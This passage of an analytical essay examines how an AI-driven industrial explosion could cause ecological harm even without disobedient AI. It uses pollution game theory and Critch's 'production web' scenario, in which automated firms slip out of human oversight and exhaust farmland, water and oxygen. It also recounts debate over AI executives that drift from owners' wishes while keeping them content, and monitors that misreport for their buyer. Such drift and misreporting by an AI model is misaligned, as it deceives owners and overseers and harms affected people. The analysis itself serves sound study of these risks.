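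Balbi and Lingam use two danger thresholds. A rapid rise of about 6°C might be enough to cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity, and at about 42°C the planet could start to lose its water to space. The formula gives a 6°C rise at about 500 times present energy use, which would take about 210 years to reach at 3% growth and between ten and eleven years at a growth rate of 0.59. Balbi and Lingam studied much slower growth, and found that even 1% a year makes a planet like Earth uninhabitable within about 1,000 years.

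Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, estimates that growth would reach a thermodynamic limit in less than 400 years, or about 26 years after a superintelligence is invented. A 500-fold increase gives a roughly similar time, because its nine doublings would take about 340 years at the average growth rate since 1750. Nine doublings in 26 years would mean one about every three years, which is slower than Binder's estimate. Much of the rest of Naudé's paper depends on more speculative arguments about how long civilisations last.

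Solar power adds less heat than nuclear or fossil power because the sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway. A solar panel adds heat only to the extent that it is darker than the ground it covers. In Balbi and Lingam's formula, a perfectly black and perfectly efficient panel adds 0.3 units of heat for each unit of power, because the Earth would have reflected 30% of that light.

Real panels add more heat, since they convert only about a fifth of the light into electricity. On grassland that reflects 20% of sunlight, a panel that reflects 10% absorbs an extra tenth of the incoming light, so it adds about half a unit of heat for each unit of electricity. On pale sand that reflects 35%, it adds 1.25 units. A nuclear plant adds about three units, counting both its waste heat and the heat from using its electricity.

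Solar power at this scale would take up land instead. Panels that average 36 watts per square metre would have to cover about 14 million square kilometres to supply 510 TW, even with no gaps between them. That is almost a tenth of the world's land, and much of the area covered would be wildlife habitat.

### Is growth this fast plausible?

Binder's result depends on AI that can do nearly all the work of producing goods, including physical work, at low cost. Binder says that today's systems are not close to that and that nobody knows whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Grilo (2026) comments in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth* that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little information about how likely it is. That seems right, because the calculation shows that machines could copy themselves quickly if they needed no workers but doesn't address whether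 anyone will build them.

Sceptics also doubt that growth could stay so high. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), from the American think tank FAI, argues that even 30% a year is hard to imagine for long. One reason is that new ideas are getting harder to find, with the productivity of American research halving about every 13 years. The growing difficulty of finding ideas is a weak objection to Binder's estimate, which assumes no new technology beyond what is needed to automate labour.

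The think tank argues more convincingly that if owners spent all their income on more factories, production would outrun demand and profits would collapse. Binder replies that firms and countries would reinvest heavily to keep up with their rivals, and that an economy reinvesting only half its output would still double every 20 months. Binder also estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output.

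Tenfold growth is a little over three doublings. Reaching one watt of waste heat per square metre takes nearly five doublings, and reaching 6°C of warming takes nine. Human wants might therefore be enough to drive the first few doublings, with their pollution and mining, but the worst heat scenarios require some other reason to keep building, such as an arms race or a huge demand for computing.

Scarce inputs seem likely to slow growth less. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, Binder's growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.46, which is still fast. In replies to readers under the name djbinder, Binder concedes that growth could slow sharply if AI needed 1,000 times as much computing as assumed, but expects falling costs to solve that before long. Some tasks may also be hard to automate. If people still had to do one task in twenty, moving every worker to those tasks would allow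 output to grow twentyfold before labour ran short. Davidson and Hadshar expect substitutes for scarce materials, because shortages have never capped economic growth.

Regulators could refuse permits, but Binder thinks this would delay an industrial explosion and probably not prevent one, since some country would allow the robots and grow rich. Slow construction would not stop it either. Four years of construction would cause an average wait of about two years before buildings became useful, which still leaves a rate of nearly 0.5.

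Rules that clean up growth look more promising than rules that only slow it, but they would have to work very fast. At a growth rate of 0.59, output rises by 80% a year, so pollution released per unit of output would have to fall by 45% a year to keep total pollution constant. That is more than four times the yearly cut that American power plants achieved for sulphur dioxide. An industry growing at that rate would also expand more than tenfold during one four-year environmental review, so governments would need to have the rules in place before the growth began.

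### Whether cleaner technology could keep up

An economy with cheap robot labour could also afford much more environmental cleanup. Solar panels have become about 20% cheaper with each doubling of the total number made, and an industrial explosion would bring many doublings within a few years. Binder's comparison uses official cost projections for an ordinary economy, so it may understate how quickly clean power would catch up. AI might also design better batteries or reactors, though it could improve drilling and coal mining too.

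Some damage would be reversible. If capturing a tonne of CO2 from the air took 2,000 kilowatt-hours, removing a trillion tonnes would take 2 million TWh, or eleven years of the world's present energy use. An economy that used 25 times as much energy could do it with less than six months of its total supply. Robots could also line tailings ponds, treat wastewater and pump polluted aquifers for as long as necessary.

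Other damage would outlast any such effort. CF4 and PFAS would still be spread too thinly to collect, and no amount of output would bring back a species that went extinct when miners cleared its habitat. A few years of dirty growth could permanently damage the biosphere, even if the economy that followed was very rich and careful.

Industry could also move into space. Balbi and Lingam see this as one of three paths for a civilisation whose energy use grows, along with ending that growth or going extinct. Factories in space could run on sunlight that would otherwise miss the Earth and radiate their heat away from it. But the first ones would need machines and fuel from the ground, and at a continuous growth rate of 0.59 a year, each five-year delay in moving would leave the industry on Earth about 19 times larger.

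## Can this happen with no misaligned AI at all?

AI systems that obeyed their owners could still ruin the land, air and water that everyone shares. The argument has five steps.

1. Each firm's AI does what the firm's owners ask, and they mostly ask for profit.
2. The owners pay for little of the damage that their plants do to other people and to nature.
3. A firm that spends money or time on avoiding damage falls behind rivals that don't.
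4. So every firm pollutes, and the damage grows with output.
5. The owners may all end up worse off than if everyone had held back, though no AI system has disobeyed anyone.

The argument also assumes that no government or agreement holds every firm to the same limit. It isn't specific to AI, since Silicon Valley's chipmakers went through the first four steps in the 1970s with human managers. AI would mainly make the process faster and larger.

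### Two firms on one river

Suppose two firms use the same river, and each earns 10 a year before counting pollution. A firm pays 4 to treat its waste. If it dumps the waste instead, the pollution costs its own owners 3 and the other firm's owners 3.

| | Firm B treats its waste | Firm B pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A treats its waste** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 3, B gets 7 |
| **Firm A pollutes** | A gets 7, B gets 3 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

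Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by polluting (7 instead of 6 if B doesn't pollute, 4 instead of 3 if B does). The same is true for B, so both pollute and get 4, though each would get 6 if neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An AI system that looks for the best choice for one owner will recommend polluting, and a more capable system will give the same advice. A fine of more than 1 for polluting would change that advice.

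Competition for customers makes the problem worse. If a polluter's lower prices also take 1 from a rival that treats its waste, the unequal results become 8 and 2, and polluting pays 2 more instead of 1. Adding firms also makes it worse. If 100 firms shared the river and the 6 of damage from each one fell evenly on all the owners, a firm would bear only 0.06 of the damage from its own waste. Each firm would still save 4 by polluting, but if they all polluted, each would bear 6 of damage.

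The dilemma exists only if the owners suffer enough from the pollution themselves. Suppose each firm's waste costs each set of owners 1 and people downstream 4. If both firms pollute, each gets 8, which beats the 6 from treating the waste, so neither wants a deal to treat it. The total damage is the same as in the dilemma, but only the people downstream object. Carbon dioxide is closer to the dilemma, because owners share the climate with everyone else, while a solvent under somebody else's street is an example of the second case.

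AI companies often compete more on time than on price, and a data centre earns nothing while it waits for turbines with filters.

Countries can get stuck in the same way. For *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem*, Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues (2026) held a two-day workshop on the chip industry with experts from universities, companies and policy. They found a conflict between national self-sufficiency in chips and protecting the environment. A country that slows its factories to clean them up risks depending for chips on a country that didn't.

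### Critch's production web

AI researcher Andrew Critch takes the argument to its extreme in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He imagines software that helps managers run companies and soon does most of the managers' work. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies make deals faster than people can, and those in materials, property, construction and utilities trade more and more with each other. Together with manufacturers that use robots, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. People get plenty of cheap goods, and workers replaced by machines get generous retirement packages.

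Oversight weakens gradually. The companies switch to digital currencies, which leave regulators little to audit. Courts look for harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. Board members can't tell whether their companies still serve people or only keep them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the web is well defended and people depend on it for their basic needs. It keeps producing until it has used up or destroyed the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

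Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up. In the bank version, governments demand detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and stricter ones have to follow or lose influence. The ending is the same each time. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going even if one person wanders off, no matter who is in front. He thinks fixing one company or one AI system would not be enough, and people would also have to reduce the pressure to compete.

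One admirer of the post doubted its assumption that much of the economy always adopts the most efficient method. Large companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers can object. The same doubt is fair for step 3, especially where restraint costs little compared with profits, as with buying cleaner copper for a data centre.

### Does the story hide a misaligned AI?

In the comments on the post, Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano, who both work on AI alignment, objected that the companies' AI systems are misaligned in the usual sense, because shareholders need breathable air and don't want production for its own sake. Christiano asked why an AI chief executive that served its shareholders wouldn't warn the board of the danger, or work as hard to secure food and oxygen as to build factories. A fully automated firm could trade and grow as fast as its rivals and still give the proceeds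 to its owners.

Christiano also thought that looking after people costs so little that owners who do it wouldn't fall far behind their competitors. Suppose one owner reinvests 95% of their income while everyone else reinvests 99%. Christiano estimated that this owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the amount reinvested, the share would fall by closer to a third.

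That argument is good for the cost of feeding and housing people but weaker for the cost of producing cleanly. In Binder's calculations, an automated economy grows much faster on fossil fuel than on solar power with batteries, and rivals could hardly ignore the difference.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. A system that gets each step right 99.99% of the time will almost certainly make an error in a million steps. He also expected owners to knowingly let their AI drift from their wishes. At first the AI chief executive checks its decisions with the board. The checks slow the company down, so the board tells it to act alone, even after it warns that its decisions will match their wishes less well. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but a board that stopped first would fall behind. The incentives are the same as in the two-firm table, with oversight in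 place of waste treatment.

Christiano answered that a system that keeps its owners satisfied while drifting away from what they want is a central example of misalignment. But he agreed that an aligned system would not automatically be good at bargaining with other systems. Critch was willing to call the production web as a whole misaligned with people, even though each company in it satisfied the people it dealt with.

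Christiano has the stronger argument about how the story ends. A company can buy food, clean water and even air for its shareholders, so an AI system that let them suffocate would be failing them, whatever its rivals did. But no company can buy them a stable climate, because its own emissions are a tiny part of the total. A perfectly loyal system could explain this, recommend a treaty and keep burning gas until there was one. So less has to go wrong for serious ecological damage than for extinction.

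Another commenter thought that a few governments could stop the process. The United States, its main allies and China accounted for more than $54 trillion of the roughly $130 trillion world economy. The commenter expected loyal AI advisers to warn these countries' leaders that they were about to die, and the leaders to respond as they do to the threat of nuclear war rather than to climate change. For damage short of extinction, however, climate change is the closer comparison.

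In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch gives a 50% chance that people gradually hand control to AI after it can match them, and then die out from effects such as pollution, resource depletion or war. He has become more pessimistic since 2021, when he put the chance of extinction through a similar race between cultures at 10% or more. Both numbers are personal judgements with no calculation behind them.

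The mechanism has changed as well. In the two-firm table nobody wants the outcome, but Critch now expects between 1% and 10% of people to accept a world without humans, some because they care only about their own goals and some because they see AI as humanity's rightful successor. AI that obeyed these people would be aligned with its users, who could get rich from industries that machines need, such as mining, construction and freight, while farming, health care and environmental protection shrank.

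### Aligned with whom?

Much of this dispute depends on whose wishes the AI follows. A system aligned with its user does what the person giving the instructions wants. A system aligned with a company pursues the company's goals, even if an employee asks for something else. A system aligned with everyone affected also considers the interests of neighbours, future generations and perhaps wildlife.

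Suppose a plant manager tells an AI system to dump waste in the river. If the system is aligned with the manager, it dumps the waste. If it is aligned with the company, it refuses only when dumping breaks company policy or risks a fine larger than the saving. If it is aligned with everyone affected, it refuses whenever the damage is greater than the saving.

In the two-firm table, a system that counted both firms' losses would treat the waste whatever the other firm did, because leaving it untreated would save 4 but cause 6 of damage. If only one firm used such a system, that firm would get 3 and its rival 7, so the firm's owners would have a reason to replace the system.

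A company's shareholders can have interests beyond its share price. One commenter on Critch's post pointed out that a company can raise its share price by poisoning the place where its shareholders live, so they gain as investors but lose as residents. Someone who owned both firms on the river would want them to treat their waste, because together they would then earn 12 instead of 8. Many people own shares in rival companies through investment funds, but each company's managers answer mainly for that company's results.

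AI that is aligned with users or companies can do serious ecological harm, just as obedient employees have. If every system were aligned with everyone affected, such harm would come only from mistakes or ignorance. But if a system refused an owner's lawful order because following it would harm a river, it would be pursuing a goal its user did not intend. By the usual definition, it would count as misaligned unless its developers had planned for such refusals.

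### Risks beyond AI's own footprint

In a December 2025 assessment for the German Informatics Society, funded by Germany's federal research ministry, Schön and colleagues look at a wider kind of harm. They define systemic environmental risks as large harms that come more from how AI changes other industries and their effects on nature than from the resources AI uses. By this definition, most pollution from chip factories, data centres and power plants is not systemic.

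Their account of the causes is close to the five steps. A company gains an advantage by shifting environmental costs onto others, and its rivals copy it. As resources get scarcer, companies move mining and refining to places with weaker rules. A company that delays a product to study its environmental effects may lose its market to one that doesn't. Rules could prevent this, but negotiators weakened the environmental provisions that the European Parliament wanted in the EU's AI Act.

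The clearest example of obedient AI comes from the oil industry. A petroleum engineer told Schön and colleagues that India's Oil and Natural Gas Corporation had used AI to choose three drilling sites, and that all three wells were productive. The engineer said such systems take account of oil and gas but leave out other things, including parts of the environment. An expert on climate technology policy feared that AI would keep oil companies competitive for longer.

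The evidence is a narrative review and six interviews, two each on farming, oil and gas, and waste. The first author chose the studies for the review from work in English, without a fixed protocol for finding them. Schön and colleagues say that the interviews illustrate their framework and don't show how common the problems are. This kind of evidence can show that a mechanism is plausible and that people in an industry recognise it, but not how big the effect is or whether it outweighs the benefits. Three good wells out of three also mean little without knowing how many the company would have found anyway. The conclusion that AI is on course to speed up environmental harm is therefore a reasonable hypothesis, but nobody has yet measured the effect.

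### Would wealth, monitoring or early warning prevent it?

As people get richer, they tend to want cleaner surroundings and can better afford them. Pollution can therefore rise as a country starts to grow and fall as it gets richer, a pattern economists call the environmental Kuznets curve. The curve fits pollutants that mostly harm the country producing them, such as city smoke and sewage. It fits CO2 much less well, because most of the harm falls on other countries and later generations. Rich countries can also get cleaner by buying metal from places like Chambishi. Wealth alone isn't enough either, and American power plants cut their sulphur dioxide largely because the law made them. In Critch's story, wealth even makes people less likely to object to pollution, because they have plenty of cheap goods.

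AI could also make it cheaper to detect pollution and negotiate limits on it. Schön and colleagues' two oil and gas experts agreed that AI has environmental benefits such as finding methane leaks. If the two firms on the river could see each other's waste, each could threaten to start polluting again as soon as the other cheated. A firm that cheated would gain 1 in the first year and lose 2 in every later year. The chipmakers' pact on process gases worked in similar conditions, with a few large companies and a shared target.

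Such a deal is hard to keep when many firms are involved or when firms can hide what they release. Arnez-Jordan and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found at least one trade-secret ingredient in a third of the chemical products used in the chip workplaces it surveyed. A monitor may also serve the polluter because it is aligned with its buyer. The head of machine learning at a waste-robotics company told Schön and colleagues that a vendor could sell a scanner that always classifies the waste a plant burns as unrecyclable, because the plant's owner wants that result.

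The effect of cheaper bargaining also depends on who has the legal rights. Neighbours who lose 30 when a plant saves 10 by dumping waste could use AI agents to negotiate with it. But if the law allows the dumping, they would have to pay the plant at least 10 to stop, and fish and future generations can't pay anything.

Slow harm gives people time to react, and sometimes they do, as when governments phased out the chemicals that destroy ozone. But CO2 passed its planetary boundary in 1987 and is still rising, even though people have noticed the problem. One commenter on Critch's post thought history has no exact precedent for people failing to coordinate for as long as the slow stories require, but nearly forty years of rising CO2 come fairly close.

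Automation could also remove some of the people who notice pollution first. In Silicon Valley, sick workers called a hotline, and a safety director found the empty tank at Fairchild. If a factory has no workers, any illness would appear first among its neighbours, and an AI system that does only what its owner asks will not alert the press on its own. Sensors could detect the pollution if regulators required them and published the readings, but somebody would have to know which chemicals to look for.
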